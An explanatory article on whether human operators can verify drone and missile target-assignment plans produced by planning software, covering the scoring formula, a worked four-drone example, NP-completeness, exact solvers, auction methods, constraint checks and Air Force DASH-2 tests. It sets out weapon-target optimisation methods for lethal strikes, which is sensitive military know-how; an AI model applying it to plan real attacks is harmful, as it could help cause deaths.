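# Whether operators can verify target-assignment plans they did not compute

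## What an assignment plan is and what the operator approves

Target assignment means deciding which of several weapons attacks which of several targets. A person can do this on a map with three or four weapons, but dozens of drones allow far more combinations than anyone can read through, so engineers use software called a *planner*. The planner computes an *assignment plan*, a list that pairs each vehicle with a target and sometimes adds times and routes. A human *operator* then reviews the plan and approves, changes or rejects it. The operator may have minutes or only seconds to do this.

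The operator did not compute the plan and could not have done so in the time available, so an approval is worth about as much as the checks the operator can make on the finished plan. According to *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of robots, no universal metric reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will stay sound once execution begins. The paper adds that many existing designs give operators little more than a static display, which can force them to go back to controlling the robots by hand when conditions change.

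Armed forces want to stop steering drones by hand. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Straits Times) reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. Ukrainian units use one operator per drone, and *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (Defense One, 2026) describes American commanders as unable to spare the troops for that.

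### The terms

A *vehicle* is any machine that carries a weapon to a target or is itself the weapon, such as a quadcopter with a warhead or an interceptor missile. Many of the drones discussed here fly only once, and for those "vehicle" and "weapon" mean the same object. A *target* is whatever the commander wants destroyed, which for a defender may be an incoming missile.

Every target has a *target value*, the number the planner uses for how much destroying it is worth. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) calls it the target's "cost", and *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) calls it a priority weight that stands for strategic importance. The number is a judgement. If the planner puts no value on the weapons it uses, only the ratios between target values matter, so doubling every value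 doesn't change any choice.

The *kill probability* is the estimated chance that a given weapon destroys a given target. The same drone can have a high kill probability against a truck and a low one against a tank. Mammadov and colleagues set it to zero whenever the target lies outside what the weapon's owner can see and reach, which removes any reason to assign the weapon to it.

A *hard constraint* is a rule that no acceptable plan may break, such as a limit on range or fuel, or a list of places that nobody may strike. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on assigning interceptors, gives the examples of launcher capacity, engagement timing and the compatibility of an interceptor with its target. A plan also cannot use more missiles than the force owns, or assign more than one target to a single-use weapon. A plan that breaks no hard constraint is a *feasible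 plan*.

A feasible plan can still be a poor one. The planner scores each plan with a formula called an *objective function* and searches for the feasible plan with the highest score, or the lowest if the formula counts losses. A feasible plan is an *optimal plan* if no other feasible plan has a better score.

### How the planner scores a plan

Operations researchers call the underlying mathematical task the *weapon-target assignment problem*: allot the weapons so as to destroy the most expected value. The score of a plan is

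expected value destroyed = sum over targets j of V_j × (1 − product over weapons i assigned to j of (1 − p_ij))

where V_j is the value of target j and p_ij is the kill probability of weapon i against target j.

A weapon with kill probability p_ij fails with probability 1 − p_ij. If several weapons attack the same target and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their failure probabilities. One minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds. The formula multiplies this chance by the target's value and adds up the results for all targets. A target that no weapon attacks adds nothing to the total.

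Mammadov and colleagues instead look for the plan that minimizes the total value expected to survive. Value destroyed and value surviving always add up to the same total, so the two versions rank plans identically. Their full objective also adds the cost of the weapons used, and Norkin has a variant that subtracts that cost from the damage. With either cost term, the best plan may leave an expensive missile unfired.

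The formula assumes that the drones succeed or fail independently, and Norkin states this assumption explicitly. If a single jammer can stop both drones on their way to a target, they will tend to fail together, and the true chance of destroying the target is lower than the formula gives.

The product also means that a second weapon on a target adds less than it would have added alone, because it only matters when the other weapon fails. Norkin shows that when every target gets exactly one weapon, the score is a plain sum over weapon-target pairs and the problem is linear. Otherwise the value of sending a drone to a target depends on which other drones go there too, and this affects everything an operator might try to judge by looking at a plan. Mammadov and colleagues criticise the usual auction methods, in which drones bid for targets, for leaving this out. This dependence is also part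 of the reason optimal plans are computationally hard to find.

### Four drones and three targets

As a small example, suppose four drones, D1 to D4, face three targets, A, B and C. The table gives the target values and the kill probabilities.

| Drone | A (value 100) | B (value 60) | C (value 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| D2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

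Each of the four drones must attack exactly one of the three targets, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 plans. All 81 are feasible because no other rule applies.

Most people would start by sending the best drone to the most valuable target. Plan 1 does this by sending D1, the best drone against A, to attack A with D2, while D3 attacks B and D4 attacks C. The chance that both drones miss A is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so A contributes 100 × 0.98 = 98. B contributes 60 × 0.3 = 18 and C contributes 40 × 0.6 = 24.

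Plan 2 breaks the rule. D2 and D3 attack A, D1 attacks B and D4 attacks C. Both drones miss A with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so A contributes only 90, but B contributes 60 × 0.8 = 48.

| Plan | Value from A | Value from B | Value from C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 98 (D1, D2) | 18 (D3) | 24 (D4) | 140 |
| Plan 2 | 90 (D2, D3) | 48 (D1) | 24 (D4) | 162 |

Plan 2 is optimal because none of the other 80 plans scores higher. It differs from Plan 1 only in that D1 and D3 swap targets, which lowers the score on A by 8 points and raises the score on B by 30. D2 alone brings A to 80, so D1 adds only 18 points there, compared with 48 on B, which no other drone threatens much.

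Plan 1 has the highest score of the 27 plans that send D1 to A, and a reasonable planning method can produce it. Mammadov and colleagues describe the Maximum Marginal Return algorithm, a fast greedy procedure that builds a plan by incremental gain and usually comes close to the optimum. A planner that adds the pairing with the largest gain at each step would pick D1 for A (90), then D4 for C (24), D3 for B (18), and finally D2 for A (8). The result is Plan 1, which has 86 per cent of the best possible score. Nothing in the plan itself shows that it is 22 points short. Whether people who review such plans notice the shortfall is a question for experiments.

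A plan is optimal only for a particular objective function under particular constraints, and in the example a small change to either one changes which plan is optimal. Norkin points out that some targets call for near-certain destruction, and he handles them with a constraint that sets a minimum overall kill probability for the target. If the commander requires at least 95 per cent for A, D1 has to go to A, because D2, D3 and D4 together reach only 94 per cent, and Plan 1 becomes optimal. Another of Norkin's objectives is the probability of destroying every target. That probability is 0.18 for Plan 1 and 0.43 for Plan 2, but it rises to 0.51 if D2 goes to A, D1 to B, and both D3 and D4 to C. The expected value of this third plan is 160, two points below Plan 2. If the objective subtracts a little more than 10 points for each drone used, and drones may stay on the ground, the best plan is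 Plan 2 without D3, whose strike on A adds only 10.

An operator who reads "optimal" on a screen learns something only if they also know which formula the planner used and which rules it followed.

### What the approval covers

An operator who approves a strike may be approving the pairing of vehicles with targets, only the list of targets, or only the commander's intent as stated in words. How much there is to check depends on which of these the operator sees.

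In several research systems, the operator approves the pairing. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), a person validates the software's interpretation of the surroundings, then its division of the mission into tasks, then the final allocation of subtasks to robots, and can drag a task from one robot to another. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a "propose-and-confirm" design in which nothing runs until the operator explicitly agrees. The operator gets a short plain-language summary, the model's full chain of reasoning on request, and the code the drones will execute. If the operator rejects the plan, the software treats the objection as a high-priority constraint on its next attempt.

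This is a lot of information, and it helps most with faults the operator can recognise from outside knowledge, such as a gust of wind missing from the model's data. It helps less with Plan 1, because none of the three views shows an alternative plan to compare it with. Plan 1 would come with a clear summary and a reasonable-sounding rationale, that the strongest drone should go to the most valuable target, and everything the operator could see would favour confirming it.

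In a lighter arrangement, the operator approves only what to attack. Systems already in use or under test work this way. The Straits Times describes Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, in which drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until they receive orders to strike targets that the operator has identified. Nemyx, swarming software from the company Auterion, has drones attack targets in priority order, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. The pairing of drones with targets can therefore change after the operator has given approval. Britain's Brimstone missile has used a simple form of this method for more than 20 years. In a salvo, the first missile goes for the highest-priority target, the second for the next, and so on. Unlike D1 and D3, missiles of one type are interchangeable, so it hardly matters which of them takes the top target.

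A target list leaves open which drones attack which targets. In the four-drone example, an operator who approves "attack A, B and C" has approved any of the 36 plans that send at least one drone to each target. The best of these, Plan 2, scores 162. The worst, which sends D4 to A, D3 to B and both D1 and D2 to C, scores 65.6.

It can also be unclear to outsiders who drew up the target list. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon ran the first experiment of a programme called Swarm Forge, in which a leader drone and three expendable attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), published by Breaking Defense, reports a different account from Auterion, which supplied the software: a single human operator designated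 the targets and left the details to the AI. By Auterion's account a person approved a target list, but it is hard to tell from the narrator's what the person approved.

In the loosest arrangement, the operator states only an intent, and the United States is now paying companies to build software for this. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, opened a prize challenge worth up to 100 million dollars for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Its partners are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which succeeded an earlier programme for buying small drones in bulk. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the orchestrator as a technology layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine execution across a whole fleet. Lieutenant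 General Frank Donovan, who directed the warfare group, said he wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, without clicking through menus.

Plain language leaves the planner a lot to fill in, including the numbers. "A first, then B, then C" fits the values 100, 60 and 40, but it also fits 100, 10 and 5, and with the second set Plan 1 beats Plan 2 by 104 to 101. An operator who has approved only the words has approved neither set of values, even though the choice between them determines where D1 goes.

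The later phases of the challenge include target acquisition and finally engagement, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The software between the commander's sentence and the drones may come from several firms. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a winning submission in which Applied Intuition would handle the swarm interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation the integration, and Noda AI the software that controls the drones. An open-source OpenAI model would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and people familiar with the matter said that it would have no part in targeting authority. But if the model mistranslated a commander's priority, the planner would still receive it as a valid order.

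The organisers have seen at least part of the difficulty. Donovan said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance to bidders, as Breaking Defense quotes it, warns that radio links will come and go. It requires the orchestrator to show operators realistically what the machines can do on their own and whether they are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". These requirements concern the system's behaviour, so an operator could understand what a fleet is doing and why without knowing that a plan 22 points better was available.

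On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, announced that it had advanced the programme, which it says lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The evaluation looked for software that lets operators task, manage and understand such a fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that evaluators ran live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different kinds of vehicle. Reducing workload is a sensible goal, but a planner can do it by giving the operator less to look at. The department has promised to publish the results when the challenge ends. Reports in February had described it as a six-month competition, but the results had not been published ten months after the launch.

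## Why the best plan is hard to find and a rule violation is easy to check

A person with a calculator could score all 81 plans for four drones and three targets in an afternoon. Each extra drone multiplies the number of plans by the number of targets, so 20 drones and 10 targets allow 10^20 plans. A computer scoring a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to score them all. The blog post *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* does the same calculation for 20 weapons and 20 targets and gets about 10^26 plans and more than three billion years.

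A problem can have a very large number of possible plans and still be easy to solve. If each of 20 drones must take a different one of 20 targets, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to pair them, and ordinary software finds the best one in a fraction of a second. Weapon-target assignment is harder because drones can share a target, and the value of each one then depends on which others are sent there.

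### What Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how the work grows with its size, and they call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as the square or the cube. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check fast. "Is there a plan that scores at least 150?" is such a question, and the evidence is a plan with such a score.

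A question in NP is *NP-complete* if every other question in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for all of them, and there are thousands, many from scheduling, packing and routing. In more than 50 years, nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. According to the post on missile defence, they did this by translating three-dimensional matching, a puzzle about sorting items into triples, into weapon-target assignment. Another blog post, *Weapon-target assignment problem*, gives a shorter proof that starts from the puzzle of whether some of the whole numbers in a list multiply to a chosen number.

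The question of whether some of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 10 multiply to 12 can be turned into a target-assignment problem. Each number n becomes a weapon that a target survives with probability 1/n. There are also two extra weapons, which a target survives with probability 1/40 and 1/24, and two targets, each worth 240, the product of the four numbers. The question is then whether any plan leaves an expected surviving value of at most 1.

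If the weapons for 3 and 4 join the first extra weapon against one target, that target keeps 240 × 1/12 × 1/40 = 0.5 points. The remaining weapons leave the other target 240 × 1/20 × 1/24 = 0.5, so the total is exactly 1. The total is higher if the numbers for the weapons that join the first extra weapon multiply to anything other than 12. For example, a product of 10 leaves 1.017. A method that always answered the weapons question quickly could therefore also answer the multiplication puzzle quickly, and that puzzle is NP-complete.

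The proof needs only two targets of equal value, with each weapon equally effective against both. The only difficulty is deciding how to group the weapons.

The theorem leaves open whether a fast method exists, and it concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so it implies nothing about a particular battle. Twenty drones and two targets allow only about a million plans, which a computer can try almost at once. People have often read more into the theorem. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, take it to mean that the running time of any optimal algorithm grows exponentially and that one must essentially try every plan, but neither conclusion follows. Still, the result influenced practice early. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the American missile-defence programme of the time, gives NP-completeness as its reason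 for using heuristics, which usually find good plans but don't prove that they are the best.

### Three claims about one plan

A planner can display a plan with any of three claims about it, and some take far more work to check than others.

Checking that a plan breaks no rule takes a few look-ups per drone. With 20 drones and a range limit, for example, someone compares 20 distances with 20 ranges. Checking that it scores 140 takes about one multiplication per drone, one more per target and a final sum. For 20 drones and 10 targets, that is a few dozen steps, and doubling the number of drones roughly doubles the work.

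"No plan scores more than 162" is a claim about every possible plan, including those not shown on the operator's screen. A single better plan would refute it, and that plan would be easy to check. But if nobody has produced one, the operator doesn't know whether none exists or whether the search missed it.

The class *co-NP* contains the questions for which every "no" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a plan that scores more than 162?" belongs to NP, because any such plan is evidence for a "yes" that a computer can check quickly. There is no known short evidence that works for every "no". If there were, every question in NP would have short evidence for its "no" answers too, since they can all be translated into this one, and NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists expect that the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. It is therefore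 unlikely that any future planner could attach to every optimal plan a short proof that it is optimal. Many individual plans do have such proofs, which can be very useful.

An operator who approves a plan as the best one accepts the third kind of claim, and checking the first two doesn't show that it is true. Plan 1 in the four-drone example breaks no rule and does score 140, but neither fact shows that it is the best plan.

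Some statements about rules are also claims about every plan. Suppose the commander sets a minimum kill probability for each target, as Norkin allows, and the planner reports that no plan meets all the minimums. A plan that does meet them can be easy to miss. With the four weapons for 2, 3, 4 and 10, if one target may survive with probability at most 1/12 and the other with at most 1/20, only one of the 16 ways to divide the weapons works, which is to send 3 and 4 against the first target and the rest against the second. The operator can confirm this plan in seconds if the planner finds it, but has no plan to check if the planner misses it and reports that the task is impossible.

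### When the best plan is easy to find

*Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) lists two special cases that researchers had already solved exactly. In one, each target receives at most one weapon, which makes the task the pairing problem that software solves in a fraction of a second.

In the other, all the weapons are identical, so the kill probability depends only on the target. Suppose each of the four drones in the earlier example had a 0.5 chance against every target. The first drone on A would add 50 points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. On B the gains would be 30 and then 15, and on C 20 and then 10. Each gain depends only on how many drones the target already has, and each extra drone on a target adds less than the one before, so the best plan takes the four largest gains (50, 30, 25 and 20), which total 125.

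This is the greedy rule that produced Plan 1 when the drones differed. Hosein and Athans prove that it is optimal whenever the score is a sum of separate gains that never grow. The smallest gain in the plan is 20 and the largest gain left out is 15, so no change can raise the score. The operator can check this, so the third kind of claim has a short proof in this case.

A swarm of identical quadcopters launched from one place comes close to this case, but once some of them have less battery or a worse angle of approach, the kill probability depends on the drone too.

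The easy case also depends on what the defender values. Hosein and Athans mostly study defenders who value the things under attack, such as cities or bases, and place no value on the incoming missiles. Suppose two missiles are heading for a base worth 100, and either would certainly destroy it. Stopping only one missile doesn't save the base. Sending one interceptor at each missile, with a 0.8 chance of a kill each, saves the base with probability 0.64, for an expected value of 64. Because the first interceptor adds no value on its own, a greedy planner would send it elsewhere and might never defend the base. Hosein and Athans note that this version of the problem is NP-complete in general, because the ordinary problem is a special case of it. By 1990, nobody had proved whether this version was easy or NP-complete when the kill probability doesn't depend on which interceptor the defender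 uses.

### What exact solvers can now do

Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own method solved problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. It used *branch and bound*, which splits the possible plans into groups and discards a group when even an optimistic estimate of its best plan is worse than a plan already found.

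The four-drone example shows how much computation this can save. Suppose the solver already has Plan 2, which scores 162 points, and considers the 27 plans that send D1 to A. One of the estimates that Ahuja and colleagues propose is calculated as if every weapon were as good against each target as the best weapon available. Using it for D2, D3 and D4 reduces the rest of the problem to the easy case of identical weapons, and the greedy rule then gives an upper limit of 144.6 for the group. That is below 162, so the solver can discard all 27 plans. It can also discard the plans that send D1 to C, which can reach at most 123.6. The plans that send D1 to B might reach 168, so the solver splits them by where D2 goes and gets limits of 162, 124.2 and 127. No plan can therefore beat 162, and the solver has established this with six short calculations, where a full search needs 80 comparisons.

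In bad cases the number of splits still grows exponentially. A solver's progress depends mostly on how accurate its estimates are.

Newer solvers get closer estimates by choosing one group of weapons for each target, such as "D2 and D3 on A, 90 points", instead of deciding on each drone separately. Operations researchers call such a group a *column*. The score is then the sum of the chosen columns' points, and the only other rule is that no drone may appear in two columns. *A new exact algorithm for the Weapon-Target Assignment problem* (Lu and Chen, 2021) describes a solver that lists columns. With 20 drones there are about a million possible groups for each target, so other solvers start with a few columns, solve that small problem, add a missing column that would improve the answer, and repeat until there isn't one. *Branch-price-and-cut* combines this search with branch and bound, and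 with extra constraints that remove impossible answers such as half a drone on each of two targets.

Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report that their version finds exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours. They also report that it scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. This is a weaker claim, because a solver can handle a problem of that size without finishing the proof that its plan is the best. For example, another exact method, branch-and-adjust, ran for up to two hours on problems with up to 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets, and ended with plans it had shown to be within 2 per cent of the best.

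General-purpose software can solve smaller problems. Norkin used a standard Matlab solver on an ordinary laptop to divide 65 weapons of three types among 14 targets in about 0.185 seconds. His method replaces the curves in the objective function with straight segments, so the result is optimal for a close approximation of the formula. The problem is also easier because weapons of the same type are interchangeable, which reduces the number of distinct plans from more than 10^74 to about 10^25.

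It is now possible to compute the best plan in time, at least when the drones fire once and the inputs are fixed. For 20 drones and 10 targets, the difficulty of the computation doesn't justify offering a plan like Plan 1. However, these speeds come from the researchers' own test problems, and because the problem is NP-complete, another case of the same size could take much longer. A planner therefore still needs a time limit and a result to return if it runs out. The operator also can't tell from the finished plan whether the planner ran an exact method to the end or stopped at a heuristic.

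### What timing, routes and moving targets add

Real plans often include times and routes, and exact methods can then solve only much smaller problems. A drone can visit 10 targets in about 3.6 million different orders. In *Cooperative Routing for an Air-Ground Vehicle Team* (2018), an exact method needed around 1,000 seconds (about a quarter of an hour) for problems with up to 40 targets. For 50 targets it needed 5,000 to 10,000 seconds (between one and three hours), which is far too long for someone waiting to approve a strike.

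*An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Floating Targets* (2026) also uses columns, each representing a complete route, and generates routes until no new one would improve the answer. If the targets move, the distance from one to the next depends on the departure time, so the solver can't look up a fixed value. Exact methods exist for moving targets too, and have been tested on up to 25 of them.

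Some planners keep the problem manageable by simplifying the score. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* describes a formulation that can include hard constraints such as timing and still guarantee an optimal plan. The guarantee applies to a linear substitute for the real score, so the planner can correctly report that its plan is optimal even when another plan has a better real score.

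A plan can also depend on results that arrive while it is being carried out. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans study weapons that a defender fires in stages, seeing the results of one stage before choosing the next. Suppose two drones, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying any target it attacks, face targets worth 100 and 60. If both must launch at once, the best plan sends one to each target and scores 50 + 30 = 80 on average. If the second can wait, the first attacks the target worth 100, and the second attacks the same target if the first misses or the other target if it hits. That scores 50 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 90. No fixed list of pairings can score 90, because the second drone's target depends on whether the first one hits. An operator who sees only the first stage's pairing sees one drone attack while the other stays on the ground, which looks worse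 than the plan that scores 80.

### Planners that run on the drones themselves

All the solvers above need one computer that holds all the data. Drones that lose contact with the ground may have to work out the assignment among themselves, and the best-known way to do that is an auction.

In the *consensus-based auction algorithm*, each drone keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for every target. In the auction phase, it bids for a target if it can beat the listed bid. In the consensus phase, neighbouring drones exchange lists and keep the higher bids. A drone that learns it has been outbid bids again, and the process ends when the lists stop changing. The *consensus-based bundle algorithm* extends this to drones that can visit several targets. Each drone builds an ordered bundle of targets. If another drone outbids it on one of them, it also gives up the targets it added later, because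 it valued them assuming it would visit the lost one first. Mammadov and colleagues point out that the two algorithms are identical when each drone can take only one target, as with drones that destroy themselves.

When all the drones have the same information, the auction produces the same plan as a central greedy procedure, and that plan is worth at least half as much as the best one. Suppose the highest bid is 100, from D1 for target X. Accepting it rules out at most two pairings in the best plan, D1 with a different target and a different drone with X. Neither is worth more than 100, since 100 was the highest bid. The same holds for every later pairing, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the auction's plan.

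The auction can lose nearly half the value of the best plan. If D1 is worth 100 on X and 99 on Y, while D2 is worth 99 on X and nothing on Y, the auction puts D1 on X and scores 100. The best plan puts D1 on Y and D2 on X and scores 198.

For bundles, the guarantee of one half also requires that a target never becomes more valuable to a drone because of other targets the drone has taken. This can fail because of fuel, since a distant target may not be worth the flight on its own but may be worth it for a drone already going to the target next to it.

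A guarantee of one half also gives an operator little assurance. For Plan 1, it means that no plan can score more than 280, but the three targets together are worth only 200.

The standard auction has a more basic problem with weapons, since it settles each target separately and ignores the combined effect of drones that attack the same target. Mammadov and colleagues mention a multi-target variant for air combat that keeps a 50 per cent guarantee, but they object that it needs synchronised rounds of communication. In their own algorithm, Distributed Marginal Return, each drone bids the improvement it would bring to the current plan. The drones accept the highest bid, discard every other bid that involves the same weapon or the same targets, and repeat with the rest. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the total improvement is the sum of the improvements from the accepted bids. But their algorithm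 also needs synchronised communication, because every drone must wait for bids from all the others before it updates the plan.

The process stops when no drone can improve the plan by changing its own target. The resulting plan may not be the best one, since a better plan may require two drones to change targets at the same time. Users can also stop the process earlier to reduce radio traffic, which an enemy could use to locate the drones.

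In the four-drone example, with no penalty for using a weapon, the drones reach Plan 1 after two rounds. In the third round D1 moves from A to B, and in the fourth D3 moves from B to A, which gives Plan 2. How long the drones keep transmitting determines whether the operator receives the plan that scores 140 or the one that scores 162.

Even the score is harder to check here. Each drone has only its own kill probabilities and sends them out with its bids, so a ground station that hasn't recorded the bids can't add up the score.

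## Checking a plan against hard constraints

An operator can check whether a plan breaks a rule without knowing its score or how the planner found it. Each comparison is easy, as the previous section showed, but the number of comparisons depends on whether the rule applies to each drone separately or to every pair of drones.

Suppose Plan 2 from the four-drone example includes routes and times. The drones launch at the same time from different sites, fly one kilometre a minute and don't come back. D2 and D3 must hit target A at the same moment, so that its defenders can't deal with them one at a time.

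| Drone | Target | Distance | Flight time | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | B | 22 km | 22 min | 25 min |
| D2 | A | 27 km | 27 min | 30 min |
| D3 | A | 16 km | 16 min | 25 min |
| D4 | C | 12 km | 12 min | 25 min |

### One vehicle and one target

The range and fuel check compares the flight time with the battery life in each row, and all four drones pass. A person can do this as well as a program can. If the drones had to return, the check would include the flight home, and D1 would need 44 minutes of battery.

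The weapon check establishes whether the warhead can damage the target. A program looks up the pairing in a table, while an operator who knows the weapons can usually answer from memory. The sensor check establishes whether the drone can find the target on arrival. This depends on the equipment and on darkness, smoke and cloud, so a program can do it only if somebody supplies the conditions on the day.

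To check a plan against a no-strike list, a program measures the distance from each target to every protected place. With 20 drones and 500 places, that takes up to 10,000 calculations, which a computer finishes almost at once. A person would look at a map with the protected places marked, which works for a few targets if the map is complete and not too crowded.

At five seconds per check, a person needs almost seven minutes to make these four checks on each of 20 drones, and more than an hour for 200 drones.

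### Totals

Other rules apply to the whole list. To check ammunition, someone counts how many weapons of each type the plan uses and compares the counts with the stock. Norkin's plan for 65 weapons of three types needs only three totals, which a person can manage.

A double assignment sends one single-use drone to two targets. It is easy to miss in a list sorted by target, where the drone's two entries can be far apart. Sorting the list by drone puts them next to each other. Assigning two drones to one target is usually not an error, so the operator has to distinguish the two cases.

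A program can find the drones that the plan leaves out in one pass through the list, more reliably than a person can. Someone still has to decide whether leaving them out was a mistake, because the planner may have kept a drone back to save its cost or to wait for the result of the first strike.

### Several vehicles at once

Every row of the table passes its own range check, but the plan fails. D3 reaches A at minute 16 and has to circle until D2 arrives at minute 27, but D3's battery runs out at minute 25.

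Launching D3 11 minutes later would make it arrive exactly with D2, but it could then collide with D1. Their routes cross 8 km from D3's launch site and 19 km from D1's. In the original plan, D3 reaches the crossing at minute 8 and D1 at minute 19. With the delay, both reach it at minute 19 and collide if they are at the same height. If D3 instead launches nine minutes late, it crosses two minutes before D1, which keeps them about 1.4 km apart if the routes meet at a right angle. D3 then circles over A for two minutes to match D2's arrival.

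All three versions have the same pairing of drones with targets and the same score of 162, so an operator who sees only the pairings can't find either fault. A map of the routes doesn't help much, because it shows the same crossing lines whether the drones pass 11 minutes apart or collide. The repair also shows that changing one launch time can break a rule the plan satisfied before, so someone has to repeat the checks after every change.

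A program that looks for collisions compares every pair of drones. Four drones make 6 pairs, 20 make 190 and 200 make 19,900. A computer can check these easily, but a person can do it for only a handful of drones. Arrival times are easier for a person to check, because sorting the drones by target and time groups those that must arrive at the same moment, and the person can read them off a timeline.

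Some vehicles can't do their job until another vehicle has done its own. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, an air battle manager, gives the example of a single task that may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Finding all of them together is slow.

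These dependencies can also form a loop. Suppose a jamming drone waits for a scout to locate a radar, the scout waits for an attack drone to clear its path, and the attack drone waits for the jammer. Each instruction looks sensible, but no drone ever moves. A program detects a loop by crossing out every vehicle that is waiting for nothing, then every vehicle that was waiting only for those, and so on. If any vehicles remain, at least some of them are waiting for each other. The work grows with the number of dependencies, and a person can do the same check on paper for a small plan.

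| Check | Who can do it | Comparisons for 20 drones | Comparisons for 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and fuel | Both | 20 | 200 |
| Weapon against target | Both | 20 | 200 |
| Sensor against conditions | A person, or a program that has the conditions | 20 | 200 |
| No-strike list of 500 places | A program, or a person with a marked map for a few targets | up to 10,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Ammunition | Both | 20 | 200 |
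| Double assignment | Both | 20 | 200 |
| Unassigned vehicles | A program finds them and a person judges | 20 | 200 |
| Arrival times | Both | 20 | 200 |
| Crossing routes | A program | 190 | 19,900 |
| Dependence between drones | A program, or a person for small plans | one per dependency | one per dependency |

### DASH-2 and the number of plans to review

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. The performance figures all come from the Air Force, through its public affairs articles or its officers' remarks to reporters. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH-2, but the published results came from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs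 the team that leads the experiments.

DASH-2 took place in July 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The battle managers worked first without the software and later with it, in 45-minute simulations. The choices included aircraft, Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber operations. The software gave the battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

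Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, said that the software took about eight seconds to generate 10 plans, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. That makes the software 120 times faster to respond, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts it at 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software was sixteen times faster. The Air Force didn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much faster the software was even in this one experiment.

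The accounts also differ on errors. Ohlund said the software's error rate was comparable to the human one, while Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true if the human plans also had many errors, but neither officer gave the human error rate. The only figure available is that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that one fix to the company's algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

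Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour. At 30 seconds per solution, an operator would need 50 hours to review 6,000 of them. In one hour, the operator could review 120, or about six of the roughly 300 solutions for each problem. If 70 per cent of the solutions were valid, 1,800 of the 6,000 would be faulty.

Nobody would read all 6,000 solutions, since the software ranked them, but the top solution for each problem still needs checking. If each of 20 solutions has a 90 per cent chance of being valid, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are valid is about 12 per cent. The top-ranked solutions may be better than average, but a ranking that ignores a rule can put a plan that breaks that rule at the top.

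### Automatic plan validators

A *plan validator* is a program that takes a finished plan and a list of rules and reports whether the plan breaks any of them. Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox wrote a well-known one, VAL, which researchers use in competitions between planning programs. VAL takes the plan, the starting situation, the goals, and a description of what must be true before each possible action and what that action changes. It goes through the plan in time order, confirms that each action's conditions hold, updates the situation, and checks at the end that the plan has reached its goals.

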